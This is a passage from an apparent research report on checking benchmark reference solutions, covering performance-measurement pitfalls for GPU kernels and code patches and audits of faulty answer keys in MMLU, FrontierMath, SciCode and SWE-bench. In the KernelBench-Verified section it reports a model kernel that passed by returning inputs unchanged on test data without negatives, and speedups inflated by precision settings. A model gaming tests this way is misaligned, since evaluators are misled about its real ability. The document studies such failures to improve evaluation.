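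The rule is cautious and treats the two versions separately instead of in pairs, so it could miss a small gain that a paired analysis would find. That hardly matters for most of these patches, because the expert patches produced a detectable improvement in runtime on 95 of the 102 tasks (93.1%). The team chose changes that the projects had labelled as performance work, wrote workloads to trigger each improvement and removed unstable cases, so this result is weak evidence about expert patches in general. They also ran everything on one MacBook Pro, so they did not measure variation between machines.

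### Clocks, instruction counts and simulators

A processor can count the instructions it carries out, and this count varies far less between runs than the runtime does. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024), who introduced EvalPerf in *Evaluating Language Models for Efficient Code Generation*, used instruction counts instead of runtimes for this reason and describe the variation as negligible. A few instruction counts might reveal a tiny improvement that would take hundreds of timed pairs to detect.

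But instructions don't all take the same time, and a program can spend much of its time waiting. The Netty developer's gain came from items that were still in fast memory, which an instruction count would probably miss. Splitting work between processor cores can shorten the wait for a result while adding instructions. A lower instruction count is therefore good evidence that a patch removed work, but confirming that users wait less requires measuring elapsed time.

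Simulators calculate how long a program would take on a modelled processor. Qi and colleagues mention that the 77,000 pairs of C++ competition programs in the PIE collection were scored this way. A simulator can give the same result every time, so even a tiny difference is visible. But it is slower than a hardware counter, and its results hold only for the processor it models. Kalibera and Jones say that a simulator with no variation isn't realistic, and they count using one as ignoring uncertainty.

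Runtime should be the measure of whether a reference patch improves on its baseline, since the benchmark will score models by runtime. Instruction counts are more useful for explaining unclear timing results.

### Checking why the code got faster

A patch can speed up a program for a reason unrelated to its author's idea. Sehgal and colleagues' November 2026 study of 82 changes by coding agents checked the reason for any speedup as well as the running time. For each kind of claim, they decided in advance what should change inside the computer. For example, a patch that is supposed to read a file once instead of many times should make the program send fewer read requests to the operating system.

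They timed each version ten times and called a change faster if the median runtime fell by at least 5% and every run of the new code beat every run of the old. They then compared this with whether the expected sign of the claimed mechanism had appeared:

| Claimed mechanism | Faster | No clear change | Slower | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 28 | 3 | 3 | 34 |
| Absent | 4 | 25 | 19 | 48 |

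When the mechanism was present, 82% of the changes were faster. When it was absent, only 8% were.

Part of this contrast comes from the method, because the expected sign for many claims was a lower instruction count, and almost anything that speeds up a program lowers it. Among the faster changes, the count fell for 88% of the mechanisms the agents had claimed and 77% of those they hadn't. Records of what the operating system did, such as file requests and time spent waiting, were more specific. With only those records, the contrast is smaller but still considerable. The mechanism was present in 20 changes, of which 14 were faster, compared with 18 of the other 62.

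One change to a photo application shows why the reason for a speedup matters. The agent that wrote it claimed that the new code loaded pictures on demand instead of all at once. The runtime fell from 2.60 to 2.28 seconds, but the new code made 3.5 times as many requests to the operating system and used 32% more processor time, spread over more threads. The speedup might disappear on a machine with fewer spare cores.

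An absent mechanism doesn't prove the idea was bad, because the agent that wrote the workloads hadn't seen the claims. Sehgal and colleagues also measured each change only once, on one machine.

The same check could help explain SWE-Perf's weak results. If a patch is supposed to store results for reuse but the test never uses the same result twice, the problem is the workload. If the test does reuse stored results and the runtime still doesn't change, the patch sped up something that took too little time to matter.

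## How far does the verdict depend on the machine and the choice of baseline?

A program that beats its baseline in a well-run experiment may still lose on a different machine or against a different baseline. The clearest evidence comes from GPU kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors, because researchers often time the same kernel against two baselines and on several GPUs.

Both baselines start from the same PyTorch program. Ordinary PyTorch, called eager mode, runs the program's operations one at a time. Compiled PyTorch first analyses the program and generates new kernels. It often *fuses* several operations into one kernel, which avoids writing intermediate results to the card's main memory and reading them back.

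In these results, expert-written code is the baseline, and language models wrote most of the challengers. *Correct First, Fast Second* (2026) notes that, for matrix multiplication and convolution, ordinary PyTorch calls highly tuned kernels from Nvidia's libraries. The results therefore can't show how often expert patches work, but they do show how a verdict can change. An expert patch's speedup also depends on software, settings, inputs and hardware.

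### The same kernel against two baselines

Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, introduced a benchmark called robust-kbench. Their system had language models write kernels and improve them over several rounds on Nvidia's H100 card. The team then timed twelve of the resulting kernels against both baselines on three cards. These are the speedups for four of them:

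| Kernel | H100, ordinary | H100, compiled | RTX 4090, ordinary | RTX 4090, compiled | A6000, ordinary | A6000, compiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 12.52 | 0.18 | 4.08 | 0.20 | 6.33 | 0.23 |
| Cross-entropy loss | 0.91 | 24.87 | 0.99 | 7.93 | 0.97 | 9.71 |
| RMS normalisation | 3.93 | 2.39 | 3.46 | 2.10 | 2.88 | 1.73 |
| Max pooling, backward pass | 1.14 | 1.09 | 0.92 | 1.01 | 0.77 | 1.43 |

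On the H100, the layer-normalisation kernel was 12.52 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch but took more than five times as long as compiled PyTorch. The cross-entropy kernel was slightly slower than ordinary PyTorch but almost 25 times as fast as the compiled version.

The layer-normalisation figures may be mislabelled. They imply that compiled PyTorch ran about 70 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch, which is a huge gap for one operation. An appendix to the paper also says that the layer-normalisation speedups are relative to compiled PyTorch, which contradicts the table's column headings. If the two column labels are swapped, the kernel beat compiled PyTorch and lost to ordinary PyTorch, so the verdict would still depend on the baseline.

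Compilation doesn't always produce the stronger baseline. On the H100, compiled PyTorch was slower than ordinary PyTorch for nine of the twelve operations. Many of these come from a small network for recognising handwritten digits, so the fixed overhead of calling compiled code was probably greater than any time that compilation saved. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* enlarges the inputs to address a similar problem. One simple operation that used to take 0.013 milliseconds now takes 6.97, so the timing mostly reflects the kernel's own speed.

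In KernelBench, models try to write faster kernels for 250 PyTorch programs: 100 single operations (Level 1), 100 short chains of operations (Level 2) and 50 whole models (Level 3). Poddar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *KernelOPT*, timed the programs in ordinary and compiled PyTorch on an H200 card and found that compilation made them 1.22, 1.56 and 1.43 times as fast on average at the three levels. A kernel 1.3 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch on a typical Level 2 problem would therefore run at about 0.83 times the speed of compiled PyTorch. According to *Dr. Kernel* (2026), most earlier work had timed kernels only against ordinary PyTorch, and models generally win less often against the compiled version.

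A fair comparison also requires stating whether compilation time counts. Wen, Wang and Jiao (2026), in *Deep Learning Compilers*, found that compilation sped up some programs by as much as 8.21 times and barely helped others, and that a program might have to run thousands of times to make up for the time spent compiling it. For example, if compilation takes 30 seconds and saves 5 milliseconds per run, it takes 6,000 runs to make up for that time. Compilation time therefore matters to a researcher running a script once, though a company serving a model to millions of users can ignore it.

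Ordinary and compiled PyTorch can both be weak baselines if the original program does unnecessary work. One KernelBench program multiplies by a full matrix whose off-diagonal entries are all zero. Scaling each row by a single number gives the same answer, and a kernel from Lange and colleagues' system that did this was 51 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch. Poddar and colleagues' system used the same shortcut and was 89 times as fast as compiled PyTorch, so the compiler hadn't removed the unnecessary work. When Lange and colleagues excluded tasks with inefficient baselines or other flaws, their average speedup on KernelBench's first two levels fell from 3.13 to 1.49.

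The code that an expert patch replaces can be wasteful too. The patch's speedup is then real, but much of it may reflect how inefficient the old code was.

### When the two sides use different precision

Graphics cards can trade accuracy for speed. Standard 32-bit numbers (FP32) store 23 bits after the leading digit. In a mode called TF32, Nvidia's recent cards keep only 10 of those bits during matrix multiplication, which lets them use faster circuits called Tensor Cores. PyTorch users can turn this mode on with one line of code, but KernelBench's standard baseline leaves it off.

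*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that running the baseline without TF32 inflates models' scores. Suppose a matrix multiplication takes 4 milliseconds in full precision and 1 millisecond in the lower-precision TF32 format. A model can write a kernel that only calls Nvidia's library with TF32 turned on. This kernel gets a speedup of 4 over the standard baseline, although it contains no better method. If the baseline also uses TF32, the speedup is 1.

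The team tested seven language models on an H200, giving each model five attempts per problem and keeping the fastest correct kernel. They changed the standard procedure by turning on TF32 in the baseline and checking each kernel on inputs with different signs and sizes. The extra inputs exposed kernels that worked only on the usual test data. For instance, one problem required replacing negative numbers with zero. The standard inputs contained no negative numbers, so GPT-5.5's kernel returned the inputs unchanged and scored a 374x speedup.

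With both changes, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88. At Level 2, almost all of the fall came from the baseline:

| Baseline and tests | GPT-5.5's average speedup at Level 2 |
|---|---|
| FP32 baseline, standard tests | 1.67 |
| TF32 baseline, standard tests | 0.88 |
| TF32 baseline, stricter tests | 0.85 |

No model had an average speedup above 1 at any level, but GPT-5.5 still beat the TF32 baseline on 53% of the problems, and the other six models beat it on 40% to 51%. Zhang and colleagues don't give the number of wins before the correction, so the share that survived it is unknown. They audited 453 of the surviving wins and confirmed only four as false. Some of the rest may be noise, because any speedup above 1 counted as a win and each kernel was the best of five attempts.

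An average of 0.88 also understates how useful the kernels are, because users can keep PyTorch wherever the new kernel is slower.

The correction may create a mismatch in the opposite direction. Zhang and colleagues changed the baseline but kept the models' existing kernels, so a kernel that multiplies matrices in full precision is now compared with a baseline that can use the faster, less precise TF32 format. One Level 2 problem suggests that this happened. A kernel by GPT-5.5 fused the four steps after a matrix multiplication, but its speedup was only 0.21. The team estimates that the baseline took about 0.95 milliseconds, so the kernel must have taken about 4.5. They say the multiplication dominates the runtime and leaves little for fusion to save. That could explain a speedup near 1, but not an extra 3.5 milliseconds. A multiplication without TF32, which can be up to eight times slower,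 could explain it.

Their experiment with BF16, a 16-bit number format, suggests the same thing. PyTorch uses the Tensor Cores for BF16 by default, so neither the kernel nor its baseline needs a special setting. In BF16, GPT-5.5 used the same fusion strategy on that problem and reached a speedup of 1.70. Its Level 2 average rose to 1.63, close to the original 1.67, and 21 Level 2 problems changed from losses to wins. Zhang and colleagues attribute the change to faster multiplication, which makes the time saved by fusion a larger share of the total. That probably contributes, but a precision mismatch in the TF32 test would produce the same pattern. Timing every kernel and its baseline with TF32 on for both, then off for both, would separate the two explanations.

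So the standard score of 1.43 may be too high, and the corrected 0.88 may be too low. Neither number is strong evidence of what current agents can do, because Zhang and colleagues evaluated the models in May 2026 and did not let them revise their kernels after seeing the timings.

Precision also affects comparisons with compiled PyTorch. Poddar and colleagues' system achieved average speedups of 1.40, 1.15 and 1.07 over compiled PyTorch at the three levels. In 17 of its 70 successful cases, the new kernel used lower precision or left the precision setting open. When the team counted those cases as no gain, the averages fell to 1.14, 1.07 and 1.04. This adjustment is harsh because some of the 17 kernels also used better methods, but it shows how much of the reported gain could have come from precision.

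### The same kernels on six cards

*KernelBenchX* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested machine-written kernels for 176 tasks on six Nvidia cards, using the same software on every card and timing ordinary PyTorch again on each one. Of the correct kernels, 18% were slower than PyTorch on the A100 and 76% were slower on the L20. Across all the cards, 46.6% were slower, and the median speedup was 1.0008, where 1 means equal speed.

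The share of slower kernels could exaggerate the difference between cards, because a kernel that is 1% slower than PyTorch counts the same as one that takes ten times as long. But each kernel's speedup also varied widely from card to card. Wang and colleagues divided each kernel's best speedup on any card by its worst. The median ratio was 2.15, and the highest was 21.4. At the median ratio, a kernel that is 1.5 times as fast as PyTorch on its best card runs at 0.7 times PyTorch's speed on its worst.

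Remeasuring the baseline doesn't remove these differences, because a kernel may suit one card's balance of memory speed and computing power better than another's. PyTorch's libraries may also be better tuned for some cards. None of the methods that Wang and colleagues tested received information about the card, so there was no particular reason to expect their kernels to suit all six.

Expert patches to ordinary software seem to depend much less on the machine than GPU kernels do. About nine in ten of the GSO and SWE-fficiency patches stayed faster on all four types of cloud machine. The percentages from GPU kernels therefore don't apply to these patches, but it is still necessary to state the hardware.

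### What a claim to beat the baseline has to name

"Faster than PyTorch" isn't a complete claim. Each of these details can change the result:

| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Version | One NanoGPT record lost its advantage when both scripts ran on the newer PyTorch |
| Settings | The cross-entropy kernel had a speedup of 0.91 over ordinary PyTorch and 24.87 over compiled PyTorch |
| Precision | GPT-5.5's Level 2 average fell from 1.67 to 0.88 when the baseline used TF32 |
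| Input sizes | Lange and colleagues' layer-normalisation kernel performed worse on input sizes it hadn't been optimised for |
| Hardware | The max-pooling kernel had a speedup of 1.14 over ordinary PyTorch on an H100 and 0.77 on an A6000 |

Anyone making the claim should also state whether they timed one kernel or the whole program. In one of Poddar and colleagues' tests, a kernel was 30.75 times as fast as its baseline when timed alone, but the whole program ran at 0.994 times its original speed. Of the 126 problems with separate results for individual kernels, 37 had at least one kernel that improved by more than 3% without a comparable gain for the whole program.

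The baseline for an expert patch is usually the commit just before it, which leaves benchmark builders less choice. They still choose the library versions, compiler settings, inputs and machine, and should publish these with the speedup.

### Every setting, an average, or one declared setting?

A benchmark that times a reference in several settings needs a rule for combining the results. The choice matters a great deal for Lange and colleagues' twelve kernels, counting any speedup above 1.00 as a win:

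| Rule | Kernels that pass |
|---|---|
| Beats both baselines on all three cards | 6 |
| Beats both baselines on the H100 | 8 |
| Beats ordinary PyTorch on the H100 | 9 |
| Beats compiled PyTorch on the H100 | 11 |
| Geometric mean of all six speedups is above 1 | 12 |

Requiring a win in every setting gives the strongest guarantee. It protects users who can't choose their card or the size of their data, and it stops a builder from hiding a loss by picking a favourable test. But the rule gets harder to pass with each added setting, and a tiny loss fails it just as a large one does. *Tile-Level Activation Overlap for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) reports kernels that beat ordinary PyTorch in 19 of 20 combinations of model and input size, often by a wide margin, yet they would fail. So would the pandas patch that deliberately sped up long tables at the expense of short ones.

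A small tolerance makes this rule more practical. Poddar and colleagues' system accepts a replacement kernel in a compiled program as long as the program's runtime rises by no more than 3%. A benchmark could similarly require a clear gain in the main setting and no serious loss elsewhere.

An average allows for such trade-offs and can reflect how people use the program. Suppose a patch has a speedup of 1.5 on small inputs and 0.9 on large ones. A user whose program spends nine seconds on small inputs and one on large ones would see the total fall from 10 seconds to 7.1. With those times reversed, it would rise to 10.7. The verdict should therefore differ between these users, and the usefulness of an average depends on how well its weights match actual use.

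The verdict also depends on the type of average. For the layer-normalisation kernel's two speedups on the H100, 12.52 and 0.18, the ordinary average is 6.35, the geometric mean is 1.50 and the harmonic mean is 0.35. AlgoTune, a benchmark that compares models' code with established libraries such as SciPy, uses the harmonic mean over its 154 tasks, according to Epoch AI. The harmonic mean gives the overall speedup for someone whose baseline time is split equally between the tasks, so large gains can't easily hide large losses. The geometric mean penalises losses less. Poddar and colleagues' Level 1 average of 1.40 over compiled PyTorch came mostly from a minority of tasks, and the median was 1.01.

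Testing at one declared setting takes the least work and is the easiest to reproduce. It also allows solutions to specialise legitimately. Zhang and colleagues describe a kernel with a loop written for exactly 64 channels, which lets the compiler remove the loop's overhead. The kernel is 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch at that size. Testing it at other sizes would penalise a standard technique.

*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to declare the hardware. It uses one card, Nvidia's B200, and calculates the least time the card could need for each problem from the amount of arithmetic and data involved. A kernel scores 0.5 for matching the benchmark's baseline and 1.0 for reaching this hardware limit. A new PyTorch release may erase a kernel's win over PyTorch, but it doesn't change the limit. However, the limit may be impossible to reach in practice, and it applies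 only to the B200. The benchmark also varies the input size, often using about 16 versions of a problem, which shows that a test can declare one card and still cover many inputs.

The weakness of a single setting is that someone can choose it after seeing the results. Builders should therefore declare it before timing anything.

The best rule depends on whether the baseline, the input size or the hardware varies. Users can choose between ordinary and compiled PyTorch, so a kernel should beat the faster of the two at the same precision, rather than their average. One program may handle many input sizes, so it is reasonable to average results across sizes, weighted by use. A reference solution needs to beat the baseline on the type of machine that the benchmark uses to score models, including labs' own machines if they run the benchmark there.

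## How often are expert answers wrong in benchmarks marked right or wrong?

Published audits have found faults in anywhere from about 1% to more than 90% of a benchmark's items. The range is wide partly because auditors select items for review in different ways, and partly because a faulty item doesn't always have a wrong expert answer. Stanford AI Lab sorts flaws into ambiguous questions, incorrect answer keys and grading issues, such as a marking program that accepts "4" but rejects "$4.00".

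Nobody can time an answer to a question against a baseline, but a similar check is possible. It has three parts:

1. The reference solution has to pass its own tests.
2. An empty or trivial submission has to fail them.
3. The reference has to survive a blind comparison with a rival answer, in which the reviewer doesn't know which of the two is the reference.

Some benchmarks fail even the first part. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, audited nine benchmarks that ask models to apply written rules to particular cases. In one of them, a tax task from a collection called LegalBench, the scorer accepts an answer p if

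|p / (r + 0.1) − 1| < 0.1

where r is the reference answer. If the correct tax is zero, an answer of zero gives |0/0.1 − 1| = 1, and the scorer rejects it. Every other whole number fails too, so no model can get credit for the four test cases, out of 96, with a reference of zero.

Other benchmarks reward submissions that leave out part of the work. One office task requires an agent to tell each manager the total cost of equipment and whether the budget covers it. Xiao and Cai sent replies that gave the right totals but omitted or reversed the budget decision, and the evaluator gave those replies full marks. In ConditionalQA, a benchmark of questions about policy documents, the scorer averages only the questions that have a prediction, so a system could raise its score by skipping questions it was likely to get wrong.

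A wrong answer key can pass the first two parts, because it matches itself and a blank answer doesn't match it. To expose the error, a reviewer needs to compare the key with a rival answer from another expert or a model. If the reviewer accepts only the rival, the key is wrong. If both answers are acceptable, the key is too narrow, and if neither is, the question may be faulty.

Reviewers who know where an answer came from may judge it differently. *PaperAnchor* (2026) tested ways of checking the numbers in AI-written research drafts. Language-model auditors who could read the recipes attached to the numbers reported 40 errors. In a second audit, auditors without the recipes disagreed with 17 of those 40 reports. Some of that must be ordinary disagreement between reviewers, but 17 of 40 is a large share.

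### When every model disputes the key

In December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder used models' answers to look for mistakes in MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on 57 academic subjects. They ran 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 of the questions. On 69 of these, all 12 models chose the same answer, which differed from the answer key, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). The key was wrong on 63, and the other six remain unresolved.

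One question asks what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone imports an entertainment system made in China. According to the answer key, both fall. All 12 models correctly answered that net exports would fall and GDP would stay the same. GDP measures what a country produces, and the purchase doesn't reduce that.

The models' shared answer was correct on 61 of the 63 questions. Of the remaining two, one had no fully correct option, and on the other the experts chose an answer that neither the key nor the models had given. An earlier expert review, MMLU-Redux, found 34 of the 63 wrong keys without using these models' answers, so the evidence for those 34 is especially strong. The evidence for the other 29 comes from a review of questions that were already suspect.

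A looser screen was much less accurate in cybersecurity. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, tested ten models on eight benchmarks totaling 48,662 questions. They flagged 1,140 questions on which most models disagreed with the answer key, and an automated verifier with a search tool checked 998 of them. It confirmed 238 label errors (23.8%) and classed 653 as false alarms. The remaining 107 fell into neither group.

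Two differences probably explain much of the gap between 91% and 24%. Yue and Vance required all 12 models to agree, while Berriche and colleagues required only a majority of ten models, several of which were small. The verifier may also have made mistakes, since it was a program rather than a panel of experts.

Agreement between models that an answer key is wrong is weaker evidence than the number of models suggests, because models make similar mistakes. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) examined three models' answers to MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions about images. When two models both disagreed with the key, they chose the same option in 64% to 74% of cases, compared with about 26% when the researchers shuffled the answers between questions. The models unanimously rejected the key on 134 questions, but those questions are only candidates for review.

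*Unanimously Wrong* (2026) similarly found that when all eight candidate answers to a medical question agreed, they still contradicted the answer key 13% to 22% of the time on three benchmarks, and 79% of the time on a fourth, much harder one. Some of the key answers may be wrong, but the questions on the fourth benchmark were written to challenge specialists, so most of the 79% is more likely due to shared ignorance.

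### Why the error rate among flagged items isn't the benchmark's error rate

Auditors who review only suspicious items will find a higher share of faults than the whole benchmark contains, and that share depends on how they select the items. *From Small to Large* (2026) covers 3,076 medical questions from four benchmarks. In its audit, the answer key was judged wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107 questions that all 12 models missed (61%), and for 60 of 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed (13%).

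| Benchmarks | Items chosen for review | Reviewed | Judged faulty | Share of reviewed items | Share of all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | All 12 models give the same answer, against the key | 69 | 63 | 91% | 1.2% |
| Four medical | All 12 models miss the question | 107 | 65 | 61% | 2.1% |
| Four medical | The four leading models disagree | 445 | 60 | 13% | 2.0% |
| Eight cybersecurity | Most models disagree with the key | 998 | 238 | 24% | 0.5% |

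Each benchmark's true error rate is at least the figure in the last column, which counts every unreviewed item as sound, but it could be far below the figure in the column before. Berriche and colleagues note that their 23.8% is the share of their flags that were right, not the benchmark's overall error rate.

Suppose 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions have wrong answer keys. A screen flags 60 questions, and reviewers find that 30 of them have wrong keys. The error rate among flagged questions is 50%, ten times the true rate of 5%. Dividing the 30 errors by all 1,000 questions gives 3%, which is too low because the screen missed 20 errors.

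A random sample of the unflagged questions fills the gap. There are 940 of these, and the reviewers check 200 chosen at random, in the same way as the flagged ones. With 20 errors among the 940, they should find about four. The estimate is then

error rate = [errors among flagged items + unflagged items × (errors in sample / sample size)] / all items

which gives (30 + 940 × 4/200) / 1,000, or 4.9%. Four errors in a sample of 200 leave a lot of uncertainty. The 95% interval for the error rate among unflagged questions runs from about 0.5% to 5%, so the rate for the whole benchmark could be anywhere from 3.5% to 7.7%. That is still much more informative than a choice between 3% and 50%.

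If a sample contains no errors, the upper limit of the 95% interval for the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, so 200 clean questions would still allow an error rate of 1.5%, or about 14 errors among the 940. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) compared reference answers with sentences from Wikipedia and found no contradictions, which gave an upper limit of 0.2% by this rule. However, 12.1% of the sentences didn't contain enough information to check the answer, so the limit holds only if the answers in that group are no more likely to be wrong than the rest.

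Auditors can also estimate how many errors a screen misses if they have an independent list of known errors. Yue and Vance's comparison included 85 answer keys that MMLU-Redux had already corrected, and their unanimity screen caught 34 of them, or 40%. If it caught the same share of all wrong keys, the 63 it found would imply a total of about 158 among the 5,406 questions, or 2.9%. The true number may be higher, since errors that are obvious to human reviewers are probably easier for models to spot too.

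Reviewing only the questions that models fail will miss any wrong answer in the key that matches the models' answers. If an outdated fact appears in both the key and the textbooks in the models' training data, every model gets the question "right" and nobody reviews it. Finding these errors requires reviewing a sample that includes questions the models passed.

Reviewing only some models' answers creates a different bias. *The Shared Word* (2026) tests models on Dutch puzzles in which one word has to fit three clues. Its researchers first looked for valid alternatives among the rejected answers of a few models, then realised this was unfair to the others. They couldn't check all 18,866 different answers marked wrong, so they reviewed every one that occurred at least six times, added the valid ones to the answer key and rescored every model.

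### Reviews of whole benchmarks

MMLU-Redux avoided selection bias by covering every subject rather than only suspicious questions. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues describe re-annotating MMLU questions, eventually 5,700 of them. Errors were spread very unevenly across subjects, and 57% of the virology questions they analysed had one. Some errors did not come from the expert who wrote the answer. For one question, the original source gave B but MMLU recorded C.

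The largest error rate from a review of a whole answer-key benchmark comes from FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI developed with funding from OpenAI. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, many of which take a specialist hours or days to solve. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It expected most of the flags to be correct but waited for a human review before changing any scores.

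The revised benchmark came out on 12 June 2026. The change log on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* page gives these numbers, from which the original totals follow:

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 (hardest) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% | 42% |

Here, 42% is a share of the whole benchmark, but it includes problems with faulty or ambiguous wording as well as those with wrong expert answers. Tier 4 had a slightly lower error rate, but Epoch AI removed 14% of its problems, compared with less than 2% in the easier tiers, perhaps because harder problems are harder to repair.

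Earlier estimates put FrontierMath's error rate at only 7% to 10%, according to *Epoch AI Revises FrontierMath Benchmark After Identifying Errors*, on the news site ValueTheMarkets. If that is right, the earlier checks missed most of the errors. Reviewing a random sample avoids the bias of checking only problems already suspected of having errors, but the estimate will still be too low if reviewers miss errors.

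### SciCode: correct programs that fail

Benchmarks that mark programs by running tests have more places where a fault can go unnoticed. In SciCode, models write code for multi-step research problems in physics, mathematics, chemistry, biology and materials science. The marking program runs the model's code and checks whether its output matches the numbers from an expert's solution, within a small tolerance.

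Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SCICODE-VERIFIED*, re-derived the answers to all 65 test problems and found 263 defects. One problem had no unique answer, so they dropped it. They classified the 262 defects in the other problems by type:

| Type of defect | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The task leaves a convention open, but the key accepts only one | 77 | The sign of a column in a matrix |
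| The reference answer is wrong | 33 | A rotation in the wrong direction |
| The result depends on random numbers | 22 | Marking requires one exact random sequence |
| The test can't tell right from wrong | 14 | An input that is the same in reverse order |
| The tolerance is too tight | 13 | A target that mostly reflects rounding errors |
| The instructions contradict the reference | 9 | A strict limit where the reference allows equality |
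| The target is invalid or impossible to reproduce | 9 | A number that no method produces |
| Surface errors | 85 | A missing digit, a misplaced bracket, a typo |

The expert's answer was plainly wrong in only 33 cases. If each of these affected a different step, that would be about one in nine of the 287 steps. Cases where the problem left a convention open were more than twice as common. In one problem, the model has to split a matrix into two factors, and an optional last operation flips some signs in both factors without changing their product. Both versions are valid, but the answer key accepted only the one with the flipped signs.

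Of the 262 defects, 192 could make the tests reject a correct solution, and only eight made them too lenient. Those 192 affected 54% of the steps but 91% of the problems. Each problem has about four and a half steps on average and counts as solved only if every step passes, so a defect in one step can cause a correct solution to the whole problem to be marked wrong.

Hu and colleagues ran 12 models on the original and corrected versions with the same set-up. These are the scores for five of them:

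| Model | Steps solved, original | Steps solved, corrected | Problems solved, original | Problems solved, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.2% | 98.3% | 23.4% | 92.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 59.2% | 89.5% | 23.4% | 81.2% |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 51.9% | 89.9% | 26.6% | 79.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 60.3% | 89.2% | 21.9% | 76.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 50.2% | 84.3% | 15.6% | 70.3% |

After the corrections, every model gained at least 29 percentage points on steps and 53 on whole problems. Most scores come from a single run, so differences of a few points between models mean little, but the gains are far too large to be due to chance. The team traced four models' results in detail and attributed each of the 164 newly solved steps to a documented correction. Random variation would probably have raised scores on some uncorrected steps as well.

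The original scores also show that a defect didn't always cause a failure. If every model had failed every affected step, no model could have solved more than 46% of the steps, but Kimi K3 solved 60%. When the task leaves a convention open, a model can happen to choose the one the answer key uses.

Adding a missing convention to the instructions also gives the model information about the reference solution. That is fair when the task can't be answered without the convention, but the auditors knew the reference answer when they decided what to add. A second expert rechecked every change, which reduces the risk that the new wording helps the model too much. A blind comparison of the original reference with the models' rejected answers would also have been useful.

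### SWE-bench: good patches with overly specific tests

In SWE-bench, the reference patch is seldom the main problem. The human fix passes every test, and the unchanged code fails the tests for the bug. The bigger problem is that the tests can reject a different correct fix.

SWE-bench Verified is meant to be a version of SWE-bench without faulty tasks. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a new audit of 138 of the 500, which OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported.

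| Fault | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand details of the human fix that the task doesn't mention | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests check extra features that the task doesn't mention | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 7 | 5.1% |
| Total | 82 | 59.4% |

In one task, the model has to make pylint, a tool that checks Python code, read type hints. These are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The developer's fix added a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name, but the name isn't in the task description. A model can solve the problem correctly, call its function something else and fail every test that depends on the import.

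Another task comes from a human patch that fixed three issues with one function in sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics. The task describes only one of the issues, but the tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described issue but failed the tests for the other two.

Both human patches did what their developers wanted. The developers wrote the tests to confirm their own changes and had no reason to allow for other solutions. The tests became unfair only when a benchmark used them to mark work by someone who hadn't seen the patch.

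Like other rates among flagged items, the 59.4% is not an error rate for the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the full 500, and nobody audited the other 362. Because o3 solved those consistently, their tests are unlikely to reject every correct solution, but they could accept wrong ones, as tests in code benchmarks sometimes do. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites research showing that many patches that pass SWE-bench's tests behave differently from the reference.

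OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited its 731 public tasks in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. The flagged tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents ran the code and investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five software engineers judged each task.

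| Review | Judged broken | Share of the 286 flagged | Share of all 731 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with a researcher | 200 | 70% | 27.4% |
| Engineers | 249 | 87% | 34.1% |

The engineers named tests that missed part of the requested feature as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents. The other common faults were overly strict tests, instructions that left out requirements and instructions that pointed to the wrong behaviour. OpenAI settled on an estimate that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

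This estimate is probably too low if the reviewers were right about the flagged tasks, since nobody reviewed the 445 unflagged ones. The engineers' total would rise to about 37% of the benchmark if 5% of those were broken, and to about 46% if 20% were. But the engineers saw only suspicious tasks, and people who expect faults may find too many. Mixing in unflagged tasks without telling the engineers would have tested both possibilities. The engineers formed a first opinion before reading the filter's analysis, which helps, but they could see which patch was the reference.

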